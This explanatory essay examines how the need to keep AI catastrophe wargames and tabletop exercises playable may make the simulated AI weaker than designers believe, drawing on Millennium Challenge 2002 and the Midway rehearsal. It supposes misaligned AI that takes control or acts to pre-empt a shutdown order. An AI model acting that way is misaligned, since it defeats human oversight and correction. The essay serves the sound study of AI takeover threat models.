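# Playability bias in AI catastrophe wargames and tabletop exercises

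## What are AI catastrophe exercises, and what would it mean for playability to bias them?

An AI catastrophe exercise is a role-play in which people act out a crisis that advanced AI has caused or may soon cause, such as a cyberattack by AI systems that nobody controls, or a race between states to build a machine more capable than any person. Think tanks and AI researchers run these exercises for officials, company staff and students. The method comes from military wargaming, whose modern form the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces to two Prussian officers in the 1820s. Its use for AI is recent but no longer marginal. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a single AI scenario that RAND, an American policy research organisation, held with 119 participants, including senior government officials.

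In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes one such session that he took part in. A dozen people sit around a conference table. One plays the US President, another plays the President's Chief of Staff, and a third represents everybody who works on AI safety. Adler is the AI player, who makes decisions for the AI systems. Each round takes 30 minutes and represents a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable. Dice rolls at the outset determine what the AI values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as its developers want. A bad roll makes the AI misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A facilitator runs the session and usually decides what the players' actions achieve. In its event listing *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics,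 and governance calls the facilitator of the same exercise "Reality" and says this person plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

An exercise has to fit about a year of world events into an afternoon and give everyone at the table something to do. If the AI is as formidable as the organisers believe a real one would be, the player acting as President may have no useful move left after the second round. An organiser who expects this has a reason to make the AI a little slower or less clever than they think it would really be.

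### The parts of an exercise

The *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. If software makes all the decisions, NATO classes the event as simulation-assisted analysis instead. In a typical wargame, players decide for opposing sides, and each side's actions change the situation the other faces next.

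In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles spend a few hours discussing how to respond to an unfolding scenario. The distinction between tabletop exercises and wargames is loose. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, treat the tabletop exercise as one kind of wargame. They place it between the decision game, which takes an hour or two and often needs no ruling on results, and the full-scale wargame, which can last a week and take a year to plan. RAND uses the tabletop format for its AI exercises. So do the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit whose exercise Adler joined, and the makers of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI.

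A run is one playing of an exercise from start to finish. In *Infinite Potential*, an earlier report from the same RAND series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario four times with different participants each time. Every run differs because players' choices and dice rolls vary, which is why the UK Ministry of Defence warns that a single run can suggest false lessons.

Every run has a starting state, meaning the date, the AI's capabilities and the political situation when play begins. The AI Futures Project says on its *About Us* page that its exercise starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that is better than human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that moment because it is the last one in their published forecast that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. The Montréal listing for the same exercise has it starting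 in January 2028. The start date determines how much humans can still do. Players who start a year before an AI slips out of control can regulate it, inspect it or refuse to build it, while those who start a week afterwards can mostly just react.

Adjudication means deciding what the players' actions achieve. It can follow rules, as in the board game Risk, where a given move under given conditions produces a given result, or it can rely on the judgement of an expert who hears everybody's moves and announces what happened. Most wargames mix rules and judgement, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. The AI exercises have leaned towards judgement. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) write that results in their early, unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", meaning that one person's picture of how AI and politics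 work. They then moved part of the game onto rules. Teams committed scarce research talent to projects on a chart of possible technologies, and rolled one die for each unit of talent.

In the preprint of their later paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) say that Intelligence Rising, which grew out of those early games, still required many on-the-spot rulings. They also concede that the game's designers facilitate it themselves, and so push its story in particular directions. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) raise a more serious concern about adjudicators in wargames generally, who stand outside the contest but help to drive it. In the worst case, they could steer it towards a result that the sponsor wanted beforehand.

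### Exercises that teach and exercises that produce evidence

Whether this matters depends on the exercise's purpose. NATO distinguishes learning wargames, which give players experience of making decisions, from analytic wargames, which give other people information about the players' decisions. One event can do some of each, but the UK Ministry of Defence repeats advice that Francis McHugh wrote for the US Naval War College in 1966 to choose one as the primary aim and direct the game toward it.

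The evidence-producing kind has varieties of its own. Elizabeth Bartels, a wargaming specialist at RAND, sorted the games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

- *System exploration* games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop.
- *Alternative conditions* games change the circumstances in which players decide, and compare the decisions.
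- *Innovation* games look for options that break with the status quo.
- *Evaluation* games judge what participants do against a standard.

Suppose the AI opponent in all four kinds of game is weaker than the designers believe a real one would be. This affects the evaluation game most directly, because an inadequate emergency plan could pass the test. An innovation game might suffer less, provided that somebody later tries the new ideas against a stronger opponent. In an alternative conditions game, if the AI is equally weak in the runs with and without an international treaty, part of the error may cancel out, and the comparison may still show how a treaty changes what governments choose. The comparison could also be badly wrong, because a safeguard that works only against a weak AI would look like a success. The effect on a system exploration game depends largely on whether the experts are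 reasoning about the world or about the game, and they may not know which they are doing.

Playability bias matters less when an exercise is used for teaching. Students can learn how hard it is for rival governments to trust each other by playing against an AI of almost any strength. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, makes a similar distinction about organisations that are too busy to design new games. Reusing an old design may be fine for educating players, but it is more of a problem when the game is meant to produce innovation.

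Writing about games in military education, however, Bartels sees a real chance that players in open-ended role-plays will learn false lessons that the play deeply reinforces. She thinks such games may do less good for inexperienced groups, and generally need a session afterwards to correct mistakes. The harm depends on what the organisers wanted to teach. Suppose an official spends four hours holding off a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the aim was to teach coordination under pressure, this does little harm. But if the aim was to convey how dangerous such a system would be, the official may go home with a vivid impression of the opposite.

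Exercises built for one purpose often end up serving the other. Avin and colleagues designed their role-play both to train people and to explore possible futures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, but they also draw on 43 playings of it for insights for policymakers. The AI Futures Project reports that more than a dozen tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, its widely read forecast. None of this is improper, and all of these groups are open about it. But Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often confuse games that explore a problem with games that can answer a question about it. Softening the AI may be harmless during play and still mislead people who read the results.

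### What "playability bias" means

Playability is the set of qualities that let people finish an exercise in the time available and stay engaged, such as simple rules, meaningful choices and an outcome that isn't settled in advance. Wargamers rightly value it. NATO assigns one member of the design team to test and refine a game until people can play it. The UK Ministry of Defence says that even defence wargames should be fun where appropriate, because engaged players absorb more and produce better insight.

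Playability bias occurs when the need to make an exercise playable causes its results to differ systematically from what its designers' own view of the world implies. The phrase is a descriptive label for a worry that people have raised piecemeal, and no one has established that the effect exists. It covers three distinct pressures.

One is balance, which means adjusting rules or resources so that each side has a fair chance of winning. Commercial board games aim to be fun and fair, as NATO notes, and may have little analysis behind their mechanics. Professional games don't have to be fair, but their controllers can still make the opponent stronger or weaker. The UK Ministry of Defence lists the level of threat among the things controllers vary, and NATO says the opposing force often plays under constraints that serve the game's objectives. In an AI exercise, balancing the game would mean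 reducing the AI advantage, the edge an advanced AI would have over human opponents in speed, numbers, skill, planning or access. A designer might allow the AI fewer copies of itself, or keep it out of military networks.

The need to give human players agency also pushes facilitators to limit the AI, even if nobody cares whether the sides are evenly matched. The UK handbook describes the players as the protagonists, whose combined behaviour should determine the course of the game. If an AI acts a hundred times faster than a government, the person playing the President can determine very little, because the matter is settled before the cabinet meets. A facilitator who wants the President's decision to count has to slow the AI down or find something it cannot do without human consent.

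According to NATO, wargames also create narratives, which should be credible, interesting and ideally enjoyable. People who spend an afternoon on a story usually want a good ending to be possible. Adler writes that the players' choices would "hopefully lead the simulation to a peaceful ending". Intelligence Rising has formal victory conditions for each team, which are presumably achievable. It also has conditions under which everybody loses, so the possibility of winning doesn't mean that players usually win.

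Each of these pressures can be present without the others. Players running a doomed government still have agency if they can choose which cities to evacuate, even though the game is not balanced. A game between two evenly matched sides is balanced, but the players have little agency if a die roll decides the outcome. An exercise can also be winnable but far from balanced, for example if the players have a one-in-twenty chance of victory. A designer who has given up on fairness may therefore still weaken the AI so that the player acting as President has decisions to make.

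### The yardstick

An exercise is biased if its results depart from what its designers' own assumptions imply, whoever turns out to be right about AI. We can't measure bias against the truth about advanced AI, because experts disagree about it and the systems in question do not exist yet.

Suppose the designers of an exercise believe that, from their starting state, a misaligned AI would take control nine times out of ten. Over a long series of runs with competent players, it takes control only five times out of ten. Playability bias is whatever part of that 40-percentage-point gap comes from changes made for the sake of playability. The rest could have other causes, such as an AI player who missed obvious moves or a rule that nobody thought through. If a second group of designers believes the AI would win one time in ten, and it wins that often in their exercise, the exercise shows no sign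 of playability bias, even if their beliefs about AI are badly wrong.

Designers' beliefs may imply things they have overlooked. They run exploratory games partly to find these, so a result that surprises them may be a discovery. It counts as bias only if it results from a concession they made to keep the game playable. This yardstick is hard to use in practice because designers rarely write their assumptions down as probabilities, and four runs cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 50 per cent from one of 90.

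Under this definition, the error can run in either direction. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of false lessons from games that understate or overstate the consequences of some factor. In AI exercises, the more natural suspicion is that designers make the AI too weak, since the human players need something to do. But a designer could also make the AI stronger or more hostile than they really expect, because players may get bored if it behaves well for several rounds.

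## What have professional wargamers learned about realism, balance and opponents who win too easily?

Hobby wargame designers try to give both players a reasonable chance of winning, because nobody wants to replay a side that always loses. They can do this without falsifying history. Weuve, Perla and colleagues write in *Wargame Pathologies* (2004) that many historical games score players against what really happened. A player commanding Germany in the Second World War may see the country's cities in ruins and still "win" if Berlin holds out until October 1945, five months longer than it really did. Because the designer has balanced the game through its scoring, the German army can be as weak as the real one was.

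A professional wargame designer has to satisfy a sponsor. A navy that wants to know whether its plan would survive an attack learns little if the designer set the enemy's strength to make the match even. If the most plausible enemy would win, the players should probably lose, and the sponsor should hear about it. But professional players are busy and have little patience for hopeless or tedious games, and some sponsors have firm views about how the game should end. Wargamers have argued about both problems for decades, and in at least one well-documented case the organisers rescued a side that had lost.

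### Realism and playability

Peter Perla, a designer at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, knows both hobby and professional wargaming. In his book *The Art of Wargaming*, he argues for a better balance between the realism of professional games and the playability of hobby ones. *Postcard From SGS 2005* (Carless, 2005) reports a talk in which Perla proposed judging realism by how closely the players' relation to the game's world matches real combatants' relation to war, rather than by the amount of detail. By that measure, a paper map with a few counters could be more realistic than a large computer simulation if the players face a real commander's problems with roughly a real commander's information.

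Perla's measure is hard to meet when the opponent is an AI. An exercise could get every technical fact right and still do badly on it if the AI waits for the cabinet to finish its discussion, because real officials might not have that much time.

Jeremy Sepinsky, CNA's lead wargame designer, argues in *Is It a Wargame?* (2021) that more rigour is welcome until it starts to spoil the players' experience. His cautionary example is The Campaign for North Africa, a board game so detailed that ten players reportedly need nearly 1,500 hours to finish it. Senior leaders will give a designer a day or perhaps a week, and they stop paying attention if the game becomes tedious. Sepinsky adds that some of his hastily assembled games changed sponsors' thinking more than well-researched ones did.

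He is surely right that a game nobody can finish is useless. But influence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a game that leaves a vivid false impression is also influential. Sepinsky recognises this danger and wants sponsors to know what the designers left out. That works for a sponsor who attends the design meetings, but less well for someone who reads the report two years later.

Booth (2023), in *Optimizing Contextual Realism*, gives the problem a more exact form. Ruby Booth works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and with Reddie, Goldblum and two other colleagues she developed what they call the wargame designer's trilemma. A designer wants three things that get in each other's way:

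- *Analytical utility* is the game's ability to serve as a laboratory in which researchers can test hypotheses.
- *Player engagement* is the feeling of involvement and focus that a good game gives the people in it.
- *Contextual realism* is the game's faithfulness to the real situation it is about.

Adding realistic detail to a game about a cyberattack gives players more to remember, so they may lose track of what is happening. It also gives the researcher more possible explanations for what players do, which makes each one harder to test. Simplifying the game into a controlled experiment helps the researcher, but players may find it lifeless or behave in ways they never would in a real crisis. But Booth points out that a realistic rule can be easier to play with than an unrealistic one, because players must keep reminding themselves of every place where the game departs from what they expect.

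No game can include everything, so contextual realism in practice means choosing which parts of reality to include, how faithfully to represent them, and which to simplify or drop. Booth suggests starting from the central question and listing every element that seems relevant. The designer then keeps the essential elements, deletes those that would only be nice to have, and repeats the process. One of her examples is SIGNAL, a game built around whether countries have tailored nuclear weapons, which are designed for limited effects.

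The method depends heavily on the game's central question. In a game about whether a government could contain a misaligned AI, the AI's speed is essential. In a game about how ministers coordinate in a crisis, a designer following Booth's advice could reasonably cut it. Both games might feature the same AI, and their press releases might report the same result on whether the humans won, but only the first would provide much evidence about containment.

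### How the cure for a dull game can spoil it

*Wargame Pathologies* is a joint study by CNA and the US Naval War College of how professional wargames fail. Weuve and colleagues define a pathology as anything that stops a game from meeting its objectives. They list about fifty, including observers who tie up the telephones that players need and analysts who lack training. Most have nothing to do with playability, and they do not group together the ones that do.

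Several of the failures involve games that players can't stand. Bored players make mischief or drop out of their roles, and they tend to get others to do the same. Players who dislike the game's core mechanic, the action they repeat each turn, become bored or hostile. Players who feel they are not in control get frustrated and behave much like bored ones. Weuve and colleagues draw here on the game-design scholars Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman, who argue that players need an uncertain outcome to feel that their decisions have any effect.

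Other entries on the list look like ways an organiser might keep such players happy. The organiser may fix the outcome beforehand, intentionally or not, so that anyone who seriously plays to win breaks the game. The scenario may rule out realistic options even though the objectives don't require it. Controllers, who run the game and decide results, may use what wargamers call a hand wave, which means allowing something unrealistic or forbidding something realistic without recording it.

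Fixing one of these failures can introduce another that is much harder to see. For example, a facilitator might notice that the player acting as President has stopped paying attention because the AI has blocked every move. The facilitator announces that the AI has made a mistake and left one data centre exposed. The President starts paying attention again and the session improves, but the report records the mistake as something the AI did.

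Designers can face pressure to make an opponent stronger as well as weaker. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay appended to the study, observes that players get bored when a scenario is unchallenging and alienated when rulings keep going against them. Designers who want to avoid both have a reason to choose an opponent of middling strength, even if they think the real one is stronger or weaker.

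Rubel also describes a distortion caused by the schedule. A defence wargame has to end on a fixed date, so when play runs slowly, the director jumps ahead to a later phase and assumes many decisions that the players never made. From then on, Rubel writes, the game is partly a story that the umpires tell. He thinks reports hardly ever mention this. Because "garbage on schedule is still garbage", he would rather let some games stop before they have covered everything and schedule another to continue from the same point.

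AI exercises like the one Adler joined routinely make such jumps, and somebody has to decide what a rapidly improving AI did in the months the players skipped.

Weuve and colleagues count it as a failure when controllers playing the enemy forget that they work for the organisers and start "playing to win" in inappropriate ways. Treating this as a failure makes sense in a training game, where the enemy's job is to give the trainees useful practice, but not in a test of a plan.

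### Mistakes that have nothing to do with playability

A weak or implausible opponent may be a mistake rather than a concession to the players. Professional games have always contained mistakes, and some of them are easy to spot in declassified rulebooks. In its 1896 rules for training games, the British War Office told officers to expect heavy losses from a frontal attack on artillery, but not to think it impracticable. The Light Brigade had tried such an attack at Balaclava in 1854. It reached the Russian guns but had to withdraw almost at once, having gained nothing.

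Between the world wars, the US Naval War College gamed a war with Japan many times, but its rules left out the Japanese Type 93 torpedo because American intelligence didn't know about it. The torpedo could travel about as far as a cruiser could fire its guns. Admiral Chester Nimitz overlooked it when he later said that, after all those games, nothing in the real war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

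The rulebooks of a set of Cold War tactical games, published between 1976 and 1984, give very different probabilities for the same weapons in apparently the same situation. The probabilities range from 6 to 96 per cent for one case of tank combat and from 26 to 83 per cent for an anti-tank guided missile. Most of these figures must have been badly wrong, whichever one was closest to the truth.

Some wargames made the enemy too strong. NATO armies spent decades gaming a Soviet invasion of West Germany, but neither the British Army's 1956 wargame nor a 1965 game called Theatrespiel accounted for the Soviet shortage of supply trucks. Before 1973, a Soviet tank division had about 250 supply vehicles. By 1980 it had 1,500 and needed more than a thousand tons of supplies for each day of an offensive. With only 250, an invasion that met real resistance would probably have run short of supplies within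 about three days.

Playability may partly explain the missing trucks, since supply is dull to play and designers simplify what interests them least. Nobody has shown that it does, though, and ignorance alone explains the missing torpedo. If an exercise included an implausibly weak AI, it would be similarly unclear whether playability or ignorance was the cause.

It can also take years to find out how wrong a game was. Millennium Wars: Ukraine, a hobby game from 2003, assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops into Ukraine and that NATO would immediately match them. The war that began in the Donbas in 2014 was fought mostly with small units, drones and propaganda, so the game looked badly wrong. Russia's 2022 invasion was much closer in size to the one in the game, although NATO still sent no army.

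Games with errors like these can still be worth playing. A designer has to work out how the parts of a problem fit together, and players practise making decisions under pressure, even if the tank tables are wrong. John Curry, a British historian and wargame designer, also values them for exposing what he doesn't know. Running cyber wargames repeatedly often left him with more questions than answers, such as how long it would take to write malware for a particular piece of critical infrastructure. A designer who finds a gap like this can research it, but a reader who sees only which side won may not realise the gap was there.

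### The rehearsal for Midway

The best-known story about a reversed result comes from Japan. In June 1942 the Japanese navy attacked Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, and lost four aircraft carriers. A month earlier, its commanders had rehearsed the attack in a game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The US Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* gives the strong version of the story, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz, the US commander, later did, with very similar results. In this version, the umpire ruled the officer's actions impossible and the Japanese got back the ships they had lost in the game.

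Rob Doane, a museum curator, gives a more careful account of the game in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). It ran from 1 to 4 May, with Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome as both organiser and chief umpire. The player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway's airfield against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and announced nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the number to three, which left *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* sank but reappeared in a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji.

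The evidence for this story is thin, though if it is true, it looks like a textbook case of a commander refusing to hear bad news. No records of the game survive, and the story rests on a single witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group. He co-wrote a book about the battle in 1951, when his Japanese readers were disillusioned with their wartime leaders. Historians have caught him in several errors. He claimed that Japanese aircraft were on deck, minutes from launching, when the American dive bombers arrived, but according to official records they were in the hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*.

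Ugaki may also have been right to reject the dice roll. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway found the carriers and dropped dozens of bombs, much as in the game, but all of them missed because high-altitude bombers could not hit a fast-moving ship. Dive bombers sank the carriers instead. The dice result was therefore close to the real outcome, but it depended on a form of attack that didn't work, and an umpire who knew the limits of high-level bombing had grounds to reject it. The Naval War College Museum's curator concludes that the decision was sound even if Fuchida reported it accurately.

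This defence applies only to the nine hits. Fuchida also complained that Ugaki frequently overruled the umpires and that every stage of the plan succeeded without the slightest difficulty. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, historians of the battle, call the game "four days of scripted silliness". A single correction can be reasonable, but when every correction helps the same side, the umpire is probably protecting the plan. Without records, nobody can check whether Ugaki was making reasonable corrections or protecting the plan.

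The original dice roll would not have been a reliable prediction either, because it came from a single run. At best, the rehearsal could have led planners to ask what the fleet would do if American aircraft caught it unprepared.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The second famous case has far better records. In July and August 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, an event set in 2007 that combined real troops, ships and aircraft with computer simulation. More than 13,500 service members took part, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The command wanted to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations, which was supposed to use better intelligence, faster planning and coordinated military, diplomatic and economic pressure to achieve in weeks what had previously taken months.

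Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, led the opposing force, known as Red. He played a rogue general who controlled part of a Middle Eastern country. He finished his own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, on 12 August 2002, but it remained secret for more than two decades. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents, says the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for the account and then released only part of it. The archive puts the cost of Millennium Challenge at $250 million.

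Van Riper knew the American side, Blue, could intercept electronic communications, so his staff sent sensitive messages by courier and his airfields directed aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. Blue had issued demands that expired on 27 July. That morning, a second group of American amphibious ships came through the straits. Van Riper (2002) says in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that his character "saw no option except to strike first". He attacked the fleet from the air, from the sea and with missiles.

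A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare reviewed the results and judged that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group recorded only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers based their figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". He says similar gaps between the simulation's results and the official ones persisted throughout, for air and land forces too.

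The limits on Red's freedom probably damaged the experiment more than restoring the fleet did, although retellings focus mostly on the fleet. Van Riper estimated how much each limit would harm the assessment of the concept.

| What the controllers did | Their stated reason | Van Riper's estimate of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Let Blue's forces reach the Gulf unopposed before play began | Blue could not revise its orders in the interval | Moderate |
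| Stopped Red from starting major attacks at night | Too few staff to run the simulation around the clock | Significant |
| Took command of Red's forces away from Van Riper on 29 July | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings, and live events were due | Very significant |
| Refused Red permission to use chemical weapons | It did not fit the enemy commander's character; later, Blue's response would have needed a higher security classification | Significant |
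| Had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

After 29 July the controllers instructed Red's units to clear a path for Blue. They told some air defences to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. Blue's sensors couldn't locate the enemy general in the simulation, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day until 9 August, when he died as they had planned. Blue's ships also fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than the navy could have owned in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper advised against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence.

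He concluded that Millennium Challenge could count only as a training exercise. He was an interested party and could see only one side of the game. For example, he complained that Blue ran almost no psychological operations, then learned that Blue had run many and that the controllers had never passed the material to him.

### The sponsors' defence

General W. F. Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing in September (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Kernan said he had chosen Van Riper for being controversial, and he accepted that much of the complaint was valid from Red's point of view. But he thought Van Riper had treated the event as a contest when it was an experiment with many other things to test.

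Kernan's defence was partly practical. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the services needed them for real operations after the attacks of September 2001. If Red had covered the landing zone with lasting chemical agents, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere. Kernan's troops had no time to wait and no other training area, so the controllers told Van Riper he couldn't use the chemicals.

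Kernan also argued that the early defeat was partly an artefact of the simulation. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to the American coast, and the simulation copied their positions. This put the simulated fleet within sight of the enemy's shore. The navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they kept shooting at civilian aircraft and shipping.

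If Kernan was right, leaving the fleet sunk would also have been misleading. Van Riper's report describes a correction that partly answers him. When the naval expert learned that a fault in the simulation had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, he removed every hit by those missiles, which restored only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. That correction doesn't account for the ships' position, and nobody seems to have rerun the attack with the fleet farther out.

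The defence is strongest on what the command was trying to learn. In one episode the controllers forced Blue's commander into a risky raid, and Kernan said they cared less about whether it succeeded than about how quickly headquarters could gather intelligence, plan and issue orders. A scripted enemy is good enough to test that. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiments, said the command had also learned from the defeat itself. A new intelligence method called operational net assessment was meant to give Blue's staff an almost complete picture of the enemy, but it failed to warn them of the attack, although their commander had sensed it coming. Kernan then held back both that method and effects-based operations, the plan for combining military and non-military pressure, because neither was ready, which suggests the command wanted more from the exercise than praise.

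Even so, the scripting kept the exercise from testing the most important claim, that rapid decisive operations would beat an enemy who thinks and adapts. A headquarters can show that it plans quickly even when controllers move the enemy out of its way, but that doesn't show the plans would work against an enemy free to respond. Kernan emphatically denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand. Joint Forces Command later conceded in its own report that controllers had constrained Red to the point where the ending was scripted, which guaranteed Blue's victory.

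Some of the trouble came from confusion about what the event was for. The Defense Department called it a wargame, an exercise and an experiment, often in the same paragraph, according to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002).

Millennium Challenge is an imperfect parallel for AI exercises. Its controllers had a timetable, borrowed aircraft and a sponsor with a concept to promote, and they were not worried that Blue's players would get bored. Of these pressures, only the timetable clearly falls under playability. An AI exercise in a conference room doesn't depend on borrowed aircraft, so its organisers can much more easily let the humans lose and start again. The similarity is that when one side won too early, the organisers changed the opponent to fit the rest of their programme.

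### When a beaten side should come back

Restoring the fleet was defensible, because thousands of people had come to train and many of them would have had nothing left to do if the game had ended in its first few days. Kernan said organisers try to salvage the training in such cases because troops' time is precious. When a reporter mentioned that refloating a sunken fleet is common in wargames, he agreed. The same reasoning excuses the return of *Kaga*, if it happened, since officers needed carriers to rehearse the next operation.

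Wargames used for teaching can depart further from reality, provided that somebody corrects the inaccuracies afterwards. In *Wargaming in Professional Military Education*, Walters (2021) describes using Battle for Moscow, a simple board game about the German advance in 1941, with US Army officers. Some students put all their mechanised forces into a southern attack, where the ground looks better. The game allows this, but the real German army could not have done it, because it was struggling to supply its troops and had to attack quickly. In the discussion afterwards, Walters has the students compare their choice with that of the historical commanders, which usually leads them to notice what the game leaves out.

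Scripting is harder to justify when a game is meant to produce evidence. The first defeat in Millennium Challenge still had some value because Cash's staff recorded it and asked why nobody had seen the attack coming. The later, scripted events could not be used in the same way. When the controllers had Red surrender two islands, Van Riper could think of three reasons why Blue had been too weak to take all four. The designers might have made Red too strong from the start. Blue's intelligence method might have failed to show its commander where to concentrate his forces. Or the simulation might have miscalculated earlier battles and left Red with troops it should have lost. The first and third would have been faults in the game, while the second would have been a serious finding about the concept. Letting Blue try for the islands and fail might have helped show which explanation was right,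 but the surrender meant Blue never had to try.

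## By what steps could playability make an AI look weaker than it would be?

At Millennium Challenge, controllers weakened the enemy by giving orders that Van Riper could list afterwards. An AI exercise could weaken the AI without any such order, because ordinary rules about turns, actions and endings can have the same effect. Designers have good reasons for most of these rules. David Banks, who teaches wargaming at King's College London, says a designer may need a mechanism that is "not based on anything real" just to make the game work. The quotation comes from *Why immersion — and not realism — is critical for wargaming*, an interview with Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that designs its own policy games.

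Such choices can change results even when nobody intends it. Banks cites John Emery's research on the nuclear wargames RAND ran in the 1950s and 1960s. The more mathematical games tended to produce more nuclear escalation than those that left room for negotiation. Emery's work is historical, so other differences between the games may explain part of the pattern. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for AI exercises.

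Playable rules could reduce an AI's advantage in at least seven ways, and a single exercise can combine several of them.

### Somebody has to think of the AI's plans

The other players need something to react to, so the AI has to do something specific by the end of each turn. A human usually invents its plans, either at the table or in a script written beforehand. The AI can then do only what that person thinks of, which removes any advantage in skill and planning that it would have had over them. Adler, for example, admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

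A club-level chess player who sits in for the world champion will still make club-level moves. The opponents may play more carefully if the facilitator tells them they are facing the champion, but that doesn't make the player any stronger.

Banks loosely paraphrases the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nobody can imagine something that never occurred to them. He offers this as a reason to play against other people, since an opponent may see a move that the first player missed. But a plan that none of the participants can think of will not appear in the exercise, however many of them play the AI.

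### Turns, actions and chairs

A dozen people can play at one table only if they take turns. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a turn of about 30 minutes represents one to three months, according to the listing by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. If everyone gets one set of decisions per turn, the AI loses much of its speed. An AI that thinks fifty times as fast as a person would do more than twelve years' worth of thinking in three months, and it could respond to a government's order within minutes of learning about it. With equal turns, it has to wait until the next turn to respond.

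According to DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, summed up the exercise as "Speed wins, scale decides". He distinguished human speed, machine speed and organisational speed. A game that gives players equal turns makes all of them, including the AI, move at roughly organisational speed.

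A facilitator can restore some of the AI's lost speed. In Adler's session, the AI became more capable every round, so its fast research still affected the game. Quick reactions are harder to restore. An AI that learns of a planned shutdown might act before the order goes out, but the AI's player cannot do this if both sides reveal their moves together and then wait for the next turn.

Long turns slow the humans down too. Each round of Intelligence Rising represents two years, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game. No real government would wait two years to respond to an emergency. But governments often take months over a decision, so long turns weaken them less than they weaken an AI.

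The facilitator's time is also limited. If six teams share a 30-minute turn and each ruling takes three minutes, the facilitator can make at most ten rulings, and fewer if the teams spend part of the turn talking. Designers therefore cap the number of actions. Intelligence Rising allows each team two policy actions a turn. In an exercise for a Contrary Research retreat, set in the world of *AI 2027*, each team can take between one and three actions at once in a six-month round.

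A cap like this is fairly realistic for a cabinet, because ministers can attend to only a few things at a time, but it removes an AI's advantage of numbers. Thousands of copies could probe company networks, write to officials and trade on markets in the same afternoon, yet the cap allows only two or three moves. A designer might let the AI player declare one very large action, such as attacking every water company in the country. But if the facilitator settles it with a single dice roll, one bad roll makes all of the attacks fail together.

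Lifting the cap would not fully solve the problem if one person still played millions of copies. Designers have room for a limited number of players and usually want one person to answer for the AI's decisions. That person can keep only a handful of plans in mind and write a few orders in half an hour. The AI also loses its division of labour. Real copies could specialise, with one group studying the President's staff while another looked for mistakes in the first group's plan.

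Playability pushes designers to protect whichever side the players are on, which in most AI exercises is the human one. *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, by contrast, announces a 2023 role-playing game in which all the players jointly act as one misaligned AI. The game's originator says it was "approximately 100% optimized to be fun", although the team gave some thought to realism. For players to enjoy a game like this, the designer has to stop the humans from switching the AI off early on.

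### The facilitator has to believe the plan

Players who lose control of the power grid will want to know how it happened. To keep the ruling fair, the facilitator asks the AI player to explain the plan and credits it only if the steps make sense. This excludes plans that work for reasons humans don't understand, which may be the ones that would make a superintelligence most dangerous. A strong chess program sometimes plays a move that looks pointless to a good human player until much later. It would be a much weaker opponent if it had to justify every move before making it.

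Time pressure on game masters probably makes this worse. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, someone who had played two AI exercises, one lasting an hour and a half and the other more than six hours, wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to people's creative strategies, but the results seemed limited by the time the game master had to make quick rulings. The complaint applied to all players, not only those playing the AI. But unfamiliar plans take the longest to judge, and an AI better than humans at planning would presumably have more of them.

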